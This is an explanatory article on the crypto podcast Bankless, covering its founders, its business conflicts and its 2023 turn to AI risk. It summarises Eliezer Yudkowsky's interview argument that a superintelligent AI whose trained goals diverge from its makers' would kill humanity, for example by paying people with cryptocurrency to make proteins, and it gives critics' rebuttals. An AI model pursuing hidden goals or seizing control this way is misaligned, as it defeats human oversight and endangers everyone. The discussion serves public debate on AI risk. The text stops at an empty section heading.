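# Bankless: the crypto podcast of David Hoffman and Ryan Sean Adams and its turn to AI in 2023

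## What is Bankless, and who listens to it?

Bankless is a crypto media company best known for its podcast, which co-founders David Hoffman and Ryan Sean Adams started in 2020. People interested in AI risk know it mostly for a February 2023 interview in which the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky told the hosts that AI was likely to kill everyone.

Crypto means currencies and financial software that run on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together so that no bank or company has to. Bitcoin, the oldest of these currencies, mostly handles payments. Bankless developed around Ethereum, a blockchain started in 2015 that also runs programs. Ethereum's currency is ether (ETH).

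### A newsletter, then a podcast

Adams began alone, with a newsletter. He had been a vice president at Premier, a healthcare company, and in November 2017 he founded Mythos Capital to invest in crypto, according to IQ.wiki's *Ryan Sean Adams*. In his launch post on the Bankless site he offered readers three emails a week: a list of opportunities on Mondays, something to try on Tuesdays and an essay on Thursdays. The first would go out in the week of 2 September. The newsletter would be free until 1 November and then cost $12 a month. He said he wouldn't help readers pick the next hot coin offering or trade short-term price moves.

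Hoffman's background was further from crypto. Born in Seattle in 1992, he earned a psychology degree, worked as a counselor at a children's mental health agency and then as a personal trainer, and in 2017 began mining ether to pay for physical therapy school. (Mining meant running computers that helped keep the Ethereum ledger, in return for new ether.) He told Leising, in *Q&A With Bankless Co-Founder David Hoffman*, that he had put $5,000 into mining machines before asking himself what he was mining, and that once he found out, he lost interest in any other career. He started his first crypto job in February 2018, as prices were collapsing, and kept putting his paychecks into ether while it fell from $1,400 toward $300. His employer, which advised on coin offerings, failed. He moved to another part of the industry, which also failed, and eventually became chief operating officer of a startup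 that turned real estate into tokens.

Hoffman's first podcast was POV Crypto, on which he argued for Ethereum and an old college friend argued for Bitcoin. He told Leising that by then the crash had left little else to argue about. He got to know Adams on Twitter, and once the newsletter had some readers, he began telling Adams to start a podcast to go with it. Adams wasn't interested at first, but he agreed when Hoffman offered, around the third or fourth message, to do all the editing and publishing if Adams would just show up.

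The Bankless newsletter began in September 2019 and the podcast in March 2020, which is mostly why sources differ on when Bankless started. Adams's launch post for the newsletter is dated 2 September without a year, but that day was a Monday in 2019, which fits his Monday schedule. The newsletter was also already running when Bankless (2020) released the first podcast episode on Monday 2 March, because the episode notes direct listeners to it. IQ.wiki dates the founding of the company, Bankless Media, to September 2020.

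### Going bankless

Adams wrote in the launch post that he wanted readers to be able to "hold, lend, borrow, earn, spend, invest, and stake" their money in crypto, without a bank. Someone who holds crypto this way keeps the secret key that controls the coins, whereas a bank customer has only a claim on the bank. Most of the other activities depend on decentralized finance, or DeFi, which consists of programs on a blockchain that do the work of a lender, a savings account or an exchange.

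Hoffman's own introduction to DeFi was MakerDAO, a lending program that launched in December 2017. He deposited ether as collateral. Against that deposit the program let him create Dai, a currency that tracks the US dollar, and he turned the Dai into dollars and moved them to his bank account. A borrower who wants the ether back repays the Dai with a fee. There is no loan officer to persuade, since the program lends to anyone who puts up enough collateral, and if the collateral loses too much value the program sells it. Plenty of people in 2018 were calling Ethereum hot air, and for Hoffman this settled the matter. (The proof, a little awkwardly for the brand, was a bank balance.)

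In a loan like that one, ether already serves partly as money, because people accept it as backing for a debt. Hoffman built a larger claim on this, "ETH is money", which an editor's note to ChainCatcher's translation of Hoffman (2026) traces to 2019. The reasoning is roughly that finance on a blockchain needs collateral that no company issues or can freeze, and on Ethereum that means ether. The more lending and trading moves onto Ethereum, the more ether people must lock up, and the total value of ether limits how much business it can back. Adams calls this "economic bandwidth". Ether also protects the ledger. Since 2022 the people who run Ethereum's computers have had to post ether as a deposit, which they lose if they cheat, so an attack costs more when ether is worth more. On this reasoning, if enough people hold ether for these purposes, others will start to hold it as savings, the way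 they hold gold, and its price will rise well above what its day-to-day uses would justify.

Committed Bitcoin supporters share the distrust of banks but reject nearly all the rest. They think the main virtue of money is that nobody can change its rules. Bitcoin will never have more than 21 million coins, and the network does so little besides payments that there is little reason to change it. Ether has no such cap, and Ethereum's developers revise the system regularly. To Bitcoin supporters, ether's usefulness for running programs makes it look like a stake in a technology project rather than money. When the podcast began, this quarrel was prominent enough to be the headline of a Fortune newsletter, Morris's *In Cryptocurrency, It's Bitcoiners vs. Everyone Else* (2020). It continues in Cubellis's *The Quiet Funeral of the Native Token* (2026), a commentary from the Bitcoin company Onramp,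 which dismissed the whole story of how coins other than Bitcoin gain value as "always marketing".

The hosts' attachment to Ethereum was political as well as financial. Hoffman told Leising in 2021 that nation states had shown they couldn't solve problems bigger than themselves, such as climate change and nuclear war, and that Ethereum might let people coordinate on the scale required. He credited Ameen Soleimani, who started a group called MolochDAO, with spreading the crypto world's name for the underlying problem, "Moloch". The term comes from an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander and refers to situations in which individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off.

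### The founders fall out over ether

David Hoffman kept 99% of his wealth in Ethereum, outside banks, according to *David Hoffman*, an older Blockworks profile. He sold his ETH in May 2026.

In *Why I Sold My ETH*, Hoffman argued that the thesis had "played out" rather than failed, and that ether had reached about the price Ethereum deserved. Money is a coordination game, he wrote, and ether could win it only if Ethereum also won several others at once. Its leaders had to stay neutral while moving with the urgency of a startup close to failure. The cheaper networks that other companies run on top of Ethereum had to make their own business decisions while staying economically tied to it. The technology had to arrive in the right order and faster than rivals' technology. He also pointed to fees. Ether's share of the crypto market peaked in 2021, when Ethereum's share of fees did. The coin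 of Solana, a rival blockchain, rose with its revenue in 2024, and the coin of NEAR, another rival, was doing the same in 2026. Ethereum provides its services at cost, which is good for users but gives investors no particular reason to own ether. Hoffman still expects the network to do extremely well.

The fee evidence is weaker than he suggests. He offers only three cases, and a speculative boom raises both fees and prices, so the two would be correlated even if neither caused the other. His point about Ethereum working at cost doesn't depend on that correlation and is harder to answer.

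Adams objected in early June. "There is no strong Ethereum without an ETH worth trillions," he wrote, as quoted in AMBCrypto's *Ryan Adams, David Hoffman clash over whether Ethereum growth benefits ETH*. According to MEXC's *Bankless Host Says Ethereum Fails Without $ETH Value* (2026), Adams thinks Ethereum cannot succeed unless ether becomes a global store of value, an asset people trust to keep its worth over time, and he has no patience with investors who back the network but ignore the coin. Hoffman replied that some clear mechanism has to drive value to ether. The two are partly addressing different questions. Adams explains why Ethereum needs ether to be valuable, but that need doesn't give anyone a reason to pay for it, which is what Hoffman is asking for.

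Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, joined the same argument in November. *Vitalik Buterin says ETH should be valued as a store of value* (Abrams, 2026) reports that he thinks investors were wrong to value ether for its fees, part of which Ethereum destroys, reducing the supply of ether. He says that case "never was as strong as it seemed" and that maximizing fees would force Ethereum to operate like a major corporation. He agrees with Adams about what ether is for, though Hoffman could still ask him about the mechanism.

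### Sponsors, Citizens and a DAO

The podcast had sponsors from its first episode. Advertising still pays for part of the newsletter, and the edition in which Hoffman explained his sale also promoted a trading contest from MetaMask, which makes crypto wallet software. The contest had a $100,000 prize pool, with the largest share going to the traders with the highest percentage returns. Promoting it seems at odds with Adams's 2019 promise not to help anyone trade short-term price moves. Bankless discloses in the newsletter's small print that it may earn commissions on some links and that its team owns crypto.

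The hosts call their audience the Bankless Nation and its paying members Citizens. Citizenship has at various times included market reports, extra podcast episodes and a private chat server, according to IQ.wiki's *Bankless*. In *Bankless Is Changing*, Hoffman (2025) asked readers to join to support Ethereum coverage and offered them Ethereum episodes early and without ads. The same post announced the move of the company's AI material to a separate feed. Blockworks' *Bankless Enhances Web3 Push With New 2.0 Launch* reported that when Bankless left the newsletter service Substack for its own site, it began to offer podcast episodes as digital collectibles, along with tokens that work as attendance badges. Adams told Blockworks that he wanted "more control over our future".

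Hoffman told Leising that startup life had put him off the grind of building something as big as possible, and that Adams felt the same. He said they liked Bankless as a "lifestyle business" with cash flows. They hired staff anyway, but the company laid off much of the team in the spring of 2026. Adams confirmed that it had laid off "a portion of our team" in a post that The American Bazaar reproduced. He said he was going into "passive mode", apart from the weekly news episode, and that Hoffman would lead.

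In May 2021 Hoffman and Adams had tried a different way of growing. Strangers kept offering them more free work than two people could use, so they launched BanklessDAO. A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, is a group that holds funds and votes through blockchain tokens. The founders gave its token, BANK, to the community. Hoffman thought selling it would defeat the purpose, which was to let members set the goals and work toward them. He told Leising that the DAO could grow to the size of a corporation without making him and Adams its chief executives.

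BanklessDAO also carried the founders' brand name, though they didn't control it. In November 2023 it asked Arbitrum, one of the cheaper networks that run on top of Ethereum, for a grant of 1.82 million of its ARB tokens to pay for content. According to IQ.wiki, critics complained that the proposal gave little detail on how the DAO would spend the tokens, and that the DAO was trading on a brand it hadn't built. Others criticized the founders, including the pseudonymous executive Foobar, who accused them of "legitimacy grifting" for acting as if BanklessDAO had nothing to do with them. On 26 November the founders announced that they would destroy all their own BANK tokens and ask the DAO's members to vote on separating the brands, since sharing one was "too confusing for the industry to accept". Both complaints had some force, and both resulted from the 2021 decision to lend the name to an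 independent group.

### The venture fund

In March 2023, days after the Yudkowsky interview, news came out that the hosts were going into investing. CoinDesk's *Hosts of Bankless Podcast Raising $35M Crypto Venture Fund* (2023) reported that Hoffman, Adams and a third partner, Ben Lakoff, were raising $35 million for very young crypto companies, and that the three made up the investment committee. The fund would be a separate legal entity but share the Bankless brand. Hoffman announced it on the Bankless site in April as Bankless Ventures. ChainCatcher's *Bankless Ventures has secured a 75% investment commitment* (2023) reported that, according to Hoffman, investors had committed 75% of the money by the end of that month. The backers included Marc Andreessen and Chris Dixon of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who had been guests on the podcast a year earlier.

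The fund created a conflict of interest. Attention from the podcast can raise the price of a young crypto project's token, and the hosts' fund might own some of those tokens. The hosts also interview people whose money they manage. Hoffman discussed the issue in March 2025 on The Smart Economy Podcast's episode *Media, Money, and Misunderstandings*, whose notes list "the firewall between Bankless Media and Bankless Ventures" among the topics.

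A firewall of that kind can keep a newsletter editor from knowing what the fund buys, but it is hard to see how it could do the same for Hoffman and Adams, who host the show and sit on the committee. Two months before that interview, the fund had sold some of its holding in AICC, a token that Bankless shows had promoted. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Bankless hosts slammed for dumping tokens* quotes a reply in which Hoffman called the sale "an impulsive mistake." In ChainCatcher's *Bankless responds again to the AICC incident* (2025), the hosts defended themselves by saying that Lakoff's side of the business had sold without telling them. That may well be true, but it would have done little to reassure listeners who had bought the token.

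### The listeners

Adams wrote the newsletter for "the average open finance user", by which he meant someone with some technical and financial literacy, a fairly high tolerance for risk and a willingness to question convention. He hoped to bring a billion people into crypto finance within a decade. He and Hoffman describe their actual audience more narrowly, as crypto investors who think of themselves as futurists.

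The size of the audience is hard to establish. Upcarta's *Bankless*, a directory entry, reproduces a blurb from when Bankless was on Substack that invites readers to join "200,000+ others". The blurb is undated company advertising, and it counts newsletter subscribers, who may not listen to the podcast. The show released more than 1,100 episodes in six years, according to a critic whose post The American Bazaar quoted in 2026.

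Yudkowsky came on the show less than three months after the AI company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. He discussed AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend. He also discussed what happens if someone builds a superintelligence, an AI better than all of humanity at every cognitive task, before solving that problem. He had worked on alignment for about two decades at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety nonprofit he co-founded, and had written about it at length on LessWrong, an online forum he started in 2009 for discussing rationality and AI.

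## Why did two crypto podcasters turn to AI in early 2023?

The immediate reason was ChatGPT. "We wanted to do an episode on AI," Bankless wrote in the notes to *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), and the hosts planned to connect the topic to crypto by the end. That spring, Hoffman gave subscribers a broader reason, that AI was an example of the problem Bankless had always been about. Critics of crypto thought people in the industry took up AI because crypto had stopped making them money. These explanations are compatible, but some have much better evidence than others.

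### ChatGPT and the crypto slump

FTX, one of the largest crypto exchanges, went bankrupt in November 2022, after a year of falling prices. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of the same month. In early February, Roberts (2023) called AI "the shiny new thing" in finance in *Crypto, A.I., and the future of trading*, an issue of Fortune's crypto newsletter. Half of the traders in a JPMorgan Chase survey had picked AI as the technology that would matter most over the next three years, up from a quarter a year before. Blockchain came third. The same newsletter linked to reports that FTX's managers were asking politicians to return $93 million in donations and that several crypto projects had gone bust. Roberts wrote that he wasn't sure how crypto fitted into the AI boom.

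Tokens from companies that combine AI with blockchains soared within a couple of days in early February 2023, according to Bloomberg's March podcast episode *AI Hype Meets Crypto Winter*. ("Crypto winter" is the industry's name for a long slump.) Castor and Gerard (2023) wrote in *Crypto collapse?* that the crypto venture capital firm Paradigm had broadened its focus to include AI by June. That month, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2023) reported in *Are A.I. and crypto the perfect match?* that the foundation behind Solana was offering grants of up to $10 million to teams working on AI and blockchains together.

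Other crypto podcasts also covered AI. Unchained invited NEAR co-founder Illia Polosukhin and Jason Warner to discuss AIs that manage DAOs and DAOs that help build open-source AI. AI was a fairly obvious topic for a crypto podcast in 2023.

FTX failed in the same month that ChatGPT came out, so the dates don't show whether Hoffman and Adams turned to AI because it interested them or because crypto was in a slump. In their interview with Yudkowsky, they talked about ChatGPT but not the slump. Adams had been playing with it, and it had written him a sweet poem. Hoffman thought his listeners were all wondering whether this was the moment AI entered their lives. He raised the money going into AI as a worry, asking Yudkowsky whether the "immense amount of capital" scared him. The slump probably made a new subject more welcome, but that is a guess.

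### The crypto questions they dropped

Hoffman and Adams write an agenda for every episode, and the one for this episode ended with crypto, AI and the metaverse (shared virtual worlds). They wanted to ask whether the crypto industry was building a system of property rights and programmable money that AIs could later use against people.

The question was reasonable because a program can own and spend money on a blockchain as easily as a human can. Banks check who their customers are, so a program can't open an account on its own. A blockchain checks only that whoever sends the coins has the right secret key. In the extinction scenario Yudkowsky described earlier in the episode, the AI pays someone to mix the proteins it needs, so it would have had a use for cryptocurrency.

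By that point Adams felt that going through the crypto questions was pointless, so Yudkowsky never got to answer them. Adams described the questions, gave what he thought Yudkowsky would say (yes, absolutely, and it makes no difference), and asked instead what a worried listener should do.

This is the best evidence of what the hosts originally had in mind. They came to AI with a crypto angle, at least part of which was about danger. If they had mainly wanted a new investment theme, they would have had good reason to keep the segment.

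Yudkowsky was also an odd choice of guest for a show about investment opportunities. Adams had read a lot of Yudkowsky's writing and had heard him on Sam Harris's podcast in 2018, so he can't have expected an optimistic conversation about apps, although he said afterwards that he hadn't expected anything so bleak.

### "Bullish for crypto"

Bankless also covered AI from an investor's perspective. In *Is AI Bullish for Crypto?*, its senior writer, William Peaster, suggested four ways AI could be good for the crypto industry. He mentions ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI announced in late March 2023, so he was writing at least a month after the Yudkowsky interview.

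One proposal was a public alternative to ChatGPT controlled by a DAO. People would receive tokens for contributing computing power to train the model, and token holders would vote on the training and on legal and ethical guidelines. Peaster admitted that this "slap a token on AI" approach could go absurdly wrong, but he called it bullish because people would trade the tokens heavily if it worked. That gives crypto investors a reason to want such an AI, but it doesn't show that the AI would be any good.

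He also wanted machine learning in smart contracts, the programs that run on a blockchain. This is difficult because the many computers that maintain the ledger each repeat a contract's work, and a machine-learning model needs a lot of computation. In the proposed solution, one computer runs the model off the blockchain and attaches a zero-knowledge proof, a short mathematical proof that it ran the model correctly. The other computers can check the proof without running the model themselves. A lending program could then change its own terms during a crash, or a savings program could look for better returns. But the proof shows only that the model ran as specified, so the model could still make bad lending decisions.

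As AI fakes spread, Peaster expected people to sign their work with the kind of secret key that controls their crypto, so that anyone could check who had published it. In this he followed Hunter Horsley, chief executive of the crypto investment firm Bitwise. Signatures would help against impersonators, but they wouldn't prove that a picture was real, because people can sign fakes. Signing also doesn't require a blockchain.

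He also thought AI would let more people make things. Someone with no technical skill could use ChatGPT and Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to launch a set of NFTs, which are digital collectibles on a blockchain. He didn't discuss who would buy them. By this reasoning, a flood of AI content would help crypto both by making people want proof of what was genuine and by filling crypto itself with AI content.

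Peaster's article for Bankless suggested using tokens to attract skilled people to train AI. It didn't mention alignment or extinction, though Yudkowsky had earlier used the show to ask people not to speed AI up.

The article is good evidence that Bankless as a company saw a chance to make money from AI. In an introductory note, the team wrote that even crypto venture capitalists "smell the opportunity". The article is weaker evidence about Hoffman and Adams, who didn't write it, though they were launching a venture fund and so had a personal interest in whatever investors wanted next.

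Amy Castor and David Gerard, two longtime critics of crypto, wrote in June that "half of crypto has been pivoting to AI" and called it "the same grift" as before. They named Paradigm, the venture capital firm Sequoia, the crypto company Circle and IBM, but not Bankless.

They also complained that people promoting AI doom were using it as an excuse to ignore real problems such as climate change and worsening conditions for workers. But they made an exception for Yudkowsky, whom they considered "completely sincere", and they counted Buterin and "many Ethereum people" among the true believers. Their criticism is therefore hard to apply to Bankless's alignment episodes, because the hosts of an Ethereum podcast could have come to believe in AI doom sincerely too.

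The complaint about the industry had plenty of substance. Humayun Sheikh, who runs the AI and crypto company Fetch.ai, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that most of the AI assistants crypto firms had announced were glorified chatbots. In November, Breitman (2023) called crypto and AI "basically unrelated fields" in *Beware of crypto grifters looking to crash the AI party* and predicted "a dumb genre of crypto-tokens" to cash in on the excitement, though such tokens had already existed for at least nine months.

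The charge fits the podcast less well than it fits Peaster's article. When Bankless brought on the economist Robin Hanson in April to argue against Yudkowsky, it advertised the episode, *We're Not Going to Die* (2023), to both AI enthusiasts and crypto supporters. In the list of topics, crypto takes up a little over two minutes, at the very end. The hosts recorded *Revolutionizing AI* (2023), released in July, at Zuzalu, a temporary community that Buterin had organized in Montenegro. Bankless mentioned in the notes that people there were discussing how to combine AI agents with Ethereum, but it focused the episode on alignment and interviewed Nate Soares of MIRI.

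Bankless did try to earn something from the Yudkowsky interview. It issued *We're All Gonna Die* (2023), a set of 100 NFTs of the episode, and promised MIRI 10% of the proceeds. Bankless already sold other episodes as collectibles, so this was not unusual. It also gave away the debrief, which usually went to paying subscribers. In the notes to *DEBRIEF* (2023), Bankless wrote that "the fate of humanity might depend on it" and invited readers to subscribe.

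A simpler commercial motive is harder to rule out. Podcasts sell advertising, and people click on titles like "We're All Gonna Die". Nothing in the hosts' statements from these months shows that this influenced them, but it could have done so without their mentioning it.

### Hoffman's letter and Moloch

Hoffman explained the move to AI in *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano*, a letter to subscribers announcing an interview with Christiano, an alignment researcher who had led a team at OpenAI. The Bankless team conceded in a note at the top that AI "may feel out-of-scope" for a crypto publication but argued that it would "touch everything". Hoffman's own arguments were more specific than this one, which would justify covering almost any subject.

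He wrote that AI threatened crypto itself. Crypto is designed to withstand attacks by banks, governments and thieves, but he thought AI might still overwhelm it. "The AI's are coming for our blockchains," he warned, without saying how. Without an explanation, his argument rests on his closing point that nobody will enjoy the future of crypto unless humanity survives, which is equally true of every other industry.

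His main argument was that alignment was "perhaps the largest moloch-trap" that people would face in our lifetimes. He said this was why Bankless had been talking about coordination "since the inception of Bankless".

Hoffman had explained the idea in September 2020, in *Ethereum*, using an example from Scott Alexander's essay. A thousand companies each own a fish farm on the same lake. In clean water, each farm would earn $1,000 a month. But the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so when all thousand pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter that stops a farm's waste costs $300 a month, so if every owner runs one, each earns $700.

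Now one owner switches the filter off. That owner saves $300 and loses only $1 to dirtier water, earning $999, while everyone else's profit drops to $699. The other owners have the same incentive. Once 400 have switched off, the polluters earn $600 each, less than when everyone filtered, and the owners still filtering earn $300. Each of them would still earn more by switching off, but if they all do, profits fall back to zero.

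Hoffman concluded that the better people coordinate, the stronger the incentive to defect. His example doesn't show this, because an owner gains $299 by switching off their filter whether all the others are filtering or none are. It shows only that each owner does better by polluting, but they are all worse off if everyone does.

In the AI version, the companies building AI are the farmers and caution is the filter. A company that slows down to work on safety bears the cost of the delay and may lose customers to a less careful rival. Hoffman made nearly the same point to Yudkowsky in a follow-up Q&A, saying that even if everyone agreed to develop AI safely, someone would have an incentive to break away and go faster.

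Hoffman told subscribers that the problem was "all coordination, all the way down." Yudkowsky, his first guest on AI, wouldn't have agreed. The fish farmers have a filter that works, but in Yudkowsky's view nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, so even a perfectly coordinated world would still have to solve the hard technical problem.

The claim that Bankless had been discussing Moloch from the start is close to true. Hoffman's 2020 essay came out a year after the newsletter began and six months after the podcast did. In it he wrote that slaying Moloch was Ethereum's highest goal, because smart contracts do what their code commits them to and so can't defect. He also wondered whether failures of coordination kill off civilizations before they can spread through space, which would explain why we haven't seen aliens. Hoffman looked to Ethereum to defeat Moloch, whereas Alexander,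 late in his own essay, had hoped that a superintelligent AI with human values might do it.

The podcast returned to the theme several times. In *Building A Better Ponzi with Ameen Soleimani* (2022), Hoffman talked with MolochDAO's co-creator about where the Moloch idea came from and how to slay Moloch. MolochDAO was a small attempt to do that. According to Epicenter's *Ameen Soleimani*, it was meant to fund the next version of Ethereum, which would benefit all users, even those who left others to pay for it. On 9 January 2023, six weeks before the Yudkowsky interview, Bankless released *Why Can't We Have Nice Things* (2023), an entire episode on Moloch with the former poker player Liv Boeree. The hosts invited her because she teaches people about it.

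Adams had already called the AI race "a giant Moloch trap" during the Yudkowsky interview, so Hoffman didn't make up the connection to excuse a change of subject. Moloch better explains why the hosts kept going after they heard Yudkowsky than why they turned to AI in 2023. Their interest in Moloch went back to 2020, so it can't explain the timing. Even in January 2023, nearly six weeks after ChatGPT's release, the topics listed for the Boeree episode included nuclear proliferation, cancer, capitalism and crypto, but not AI.

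The theme was also commercially useful, since anyone who believed Ethereum would save humanity from itself had another reason to own ether. Hoffman wrote the 2020 essay during a boom and urged readers to teach newcomers about Moloch so that people who came for the money would stay for the revolution.

### Crypto money at MIRI

People who had made money in crypto had been funding Yudkowsky's research for about a decade. In 2013, a gift of Ripple's currency from Ripple co-founder Jed McCaleb made up 33% of contributions to MIRI, according to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018). In 2017, when crypto prices were soaring, MIRI raised $5.8 million, about 42% of it in cryptocurrency. The share was 66% in the year-end campaign, described in MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018). MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) describes still larger gifts that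 followed.

| Year | Donor | Currency | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Anonymous investor | ether | $1.01 million |
| 2017 | Vitalik Buterin | ether | $764,970 |
| 2017 | Christian Calderon | bitcoin | $367,575 |
| 2017 | Three professional poker players | bitcoin | $295,899 |
| 2021 | The same anonymous investor | MKR | $15,592,829 |
| 2021 | Vitalik Buterin | ether | $4,378,159 |

MIRI's fundraising post gives a different figure for Buterin's 2017 gift, $763,970, presumably because of a slip in one place or the other. MKR is the token whose holders govern MakerDAO, the lending program that had won Hoffman over to DeFi. The anonymous donor let MIRI spend at most $2.5 million of the 2021 gift each year through 2024, with the rest available in 2025. Yudkowsky's institute therefore still had crypto money to spend when he came on Bankless.

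Adams knew about some of the crypto donations to MIRI. He asked Yudkowsky what MIRI had done with the money, and at the end of the episode he sent listeners to MIRI's website and mentioned that Buterin had donated. Yudkowsky thanked the crypto community and told the hosts it had "really made a difference."

There's no sign that the donations led to the invitation. The money went to MIRI and gave Bankless no stake in the subject. Adams suggested a joint episode with Buterin and Yudkowsky but said the hosts hadn't talked to Buterin about it, which is weak evidence against Buterin having set up the interview. Adams also told Yudkowsky that the people he knew in crypto weren't very familiar with AI, so the concern among Ethereum's wealthiest donors doesn't seem to have reached everyone around him.

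The hosts' reading may have mattered more. Alexander used to write for LessWrong, and Ethereum supporters who passed his Moloch essay around in 2018 and 2019 could have reached Yudkowsky's writing in a click or two. Adams called LessWrong "a fantastic blog" when he introduced Yudkowsky. That would explain why the hosts thought of him when planning an episode about ChatGPT, though neither said in the interview how they had picked him.

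## How did the Yudkowsky interview make Bankless a venue for AI risk?

Yudkowsky had time for podcasts in February 2023 because he was on sabbatical. He told Hoffman and Adams that it had become clear everyone was going to die and that he felt burned out. He called the interview an experiment and said it would probably do more harm than good, because it would bring in people with clever ideas that don't work.

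Bankless released the episode on 20 February. Adams began by asking how worried people should be about ChatGPT. Yudkowsky said not at all, since it wasn't smart enough to do anything really wrong, "or really right either". The conversation then got much darker, and the hosts abandoned the rest of their agenda, including the crypto questions.

Soon afterwards they recorded an introduction. Adams told people not to listen if they weren't ready for an existential crisis, and added that he was "kind of serious". He wanted to refute Yudkowsky but didn't know enough to try. Hoffman was calmer and seemed surprised that it had hit Adams so hard. Adams also thought they could have done a better job as interviewers. Yudkowsky's answers had caught them flat-footed at times, he said, and he had asked too many questions at once. (Yudkowsky had pointed this out twice during the recording.)

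Yudkowsky argued that companies will keep building more capable AI until one system can outthink all of humanity, and that nobody knows how to control such a system's goals. Training selects for outward behavior, but the goals that develop inside can be different, just as evolution selected people for passing on their genes and people still invented condoms. An AI whose goals leave people out would still have a use for their atoms, so he said it would kill everyone, quickly and without warning. Scientists normally learn from failed attempts, but nobody would survive this one to try again. He argued that the companies wouldn't stop in time, because AI makes money until it becomes lethal and nobody can calculate where that threshold is.

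### "We're all crypto investors here"

Yudkowsky's definition of superintelligence was the step in his argument that best suited this audience. He wanted to explain it using the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect the available information, but wasn't sure that listeners knew it. Adams told him that they were all crypto investors.

Yudkowsky believes the efficient-market hypothesis holds relative to a particular person, but not in general. Suppose a trader expects a stock that costs $100 today to be worth $110 next week. If the market is efficient relative to that trader, the price already reflects everything the trader knows, so the trader should give up the $110 forecast and accept the market's. The price may still be wrong, but the trader can't tell in which direction. Yudkowsky thought even an arrogant person with realistic beliefs would claim to know better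 than the market about only one price in a million.

He then applied the same idea to actions, using the chess program Stockfish. Its move may not be the best possible, but a person who replaces it with a different move will do worse. A superintelligence, as he defined it, would have that advantage over all of humanity on every kind of problem, so anyone who thought they saw a better way for it to reach its goals would be mistaken.

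The comparison makes superintelligence sound less like magic. Adams took Yudkowsky to mean an AI that knows every move in advance, but Yudkowsky said it would only need good estimates of what people might do and a reply ready for each of their good moves. The stock market isn't omniscient either, yet most people can't beat it. The chess version also explains how Yudkowsky could be so sure of the outcome without knowing what the AI would do, just as a beginner can predict that Stockfish will win without being able to predict its next move.

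But markets are hard to beat because many traders compete to find mistakes and make money by correcting them. A single AI has no crowd of rivals correcting its plans, so markets give little reason to expect that an AI would be as hard to beat. Stockfish is a closer comparison, though Yudkowsky noted that it plays "on a very narrow board".

Choosing the best available action doesn't guarantee success. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that even a perfect Go player would lose to a strong program given a large enough head start. An AI that begins with no factories and no body might be in that position. Yudkowsky needs the further claim that a superintelligence could invent a way to overcome this disadvantage, which doesn't follow from the definition.

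Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, called Yudkowsky's definition "way too high a bar" in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, beat most people on a variety of exams but couldn't reliably count the words in a sentence. Pope expected later systems to be uneven too, so an AI could be dangerous while people were still better at some things. People would have a real chance of outwitting such an AI, but the danger would arrive before any system met Yudkowsky's definition.

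The definition also leaves open what the AI wants. A superintelligence devoted to human welfare would be just as hard to improve on, so the case for doom depends on the separate argument about training. (Crypto investors were also an odd group to agree that they can't beat the market. Adams had opened the episode by promising to teach them how to "front run the opportunity".)

### Listeners argue back

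Bankless released a free 31-minute debrief the next day. The artwork for the Bankless collectible came from a 19-second passage in which Yudkowsky explained that nobody knows how to make a good AI.

After the recording, Yudkowsky offered to come back and answer listeners' questions, and he did so in a live Twitter session that also promoted the collectible. One listener saw a "pretty huge hole" in his scenario, because the AI would depend on people for physical work. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would need people only until they had built it something better. Hoffman thought this assumed robots that didn't exist yet. Yudkowsky said it assumed only that the AI was smart enough to invent the technology.

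Another listener asked why the AI would kill us at all, and Adams suggested that it might just leave Earth and ignore us. Yudkowsky said it could, but that consuming the energy on Earth's surface would let it start colonizing the universe slightly sooner. He agreed that an AI that cared about people even a tiny bit would spare them. But he thought making it care a tiny bit was as hard as making it care completely, just as a computer that runs Windows only occasionally still needs all of Windows. This assumes that concern for people has to be built in full or not at all, but an AI trained on human writing might pick up a weak or distorted version by accident.

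Members of the Bankless chat server asked whether an AI trained on human data would absorb human values. Yudkowsky saw "a distant glimmer of hope" in this idea. He thought such an AI would probably understand people to some extent, but that nobody knew how to find that part of its knowledge and use it to direct the AI's plans.

Some listeners dismissed Yudkowsky as the latest in a long line of people predicting the end of the world. He answered that you can't find out how AI works by psychoanalyzing the people who talk about it. The reply is fair, but it doesn't support his own prediction.

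LessWrong users posted transcripts of the interview and the question session, but these contained many errors, such as a "fish-and-chain" reaction where Yudkowsky was discussing nuclear fission. About two weeks after the episode, Rob Bensinger of MIRI posted corrected versions on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, and LessWrong later adopted his text.

Some readers of the transcripts were easier on the interviewers than Adams had been. One LessWrong commenter, who grew more convinced that Yudkowsky was wrong as he spoke, thought the hosts looked "pretty sane" and their objections were very reasonable. Another complained that Yudkowsky kept going off on tangents that wouldn't help an outsider follow him.

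Pope's reply was much more thorough. He had noticed that optimists tended not to engage with Yudkowsky's specific arguments, so he went through the podcast in order and answered them. He put the chance of doom at around 5%. One of his main targets was Yudkowsky's comparison of AI training with evolution. Pope argued that evolution shaped how people learn but couldn't directly shape what they value, and that it couldn't make our ancestors care about genetic fitness because they had no such concept. He said that training acts directly on an AI's thinking, and that an AI trained on human writing will have a concept of human values.

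This objection is serious if powerful AI is built much like the language models of 2023, as Pope expected. Yudkowsky had told the hosts that he didn't think that line of technology would end the world, though he said a much later version might, so he and Pope were partly arguing about different kinds of AI.

The video that Bankless (2023) put on YouTube had at least 294,537 views by September 2025. That is a lot for more than an hour and a half on alignment, but extinction didn't become a mass public concern until later. In September 2026, a post by a researcher resigning from the AI company Anthropic drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

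### Second opinions

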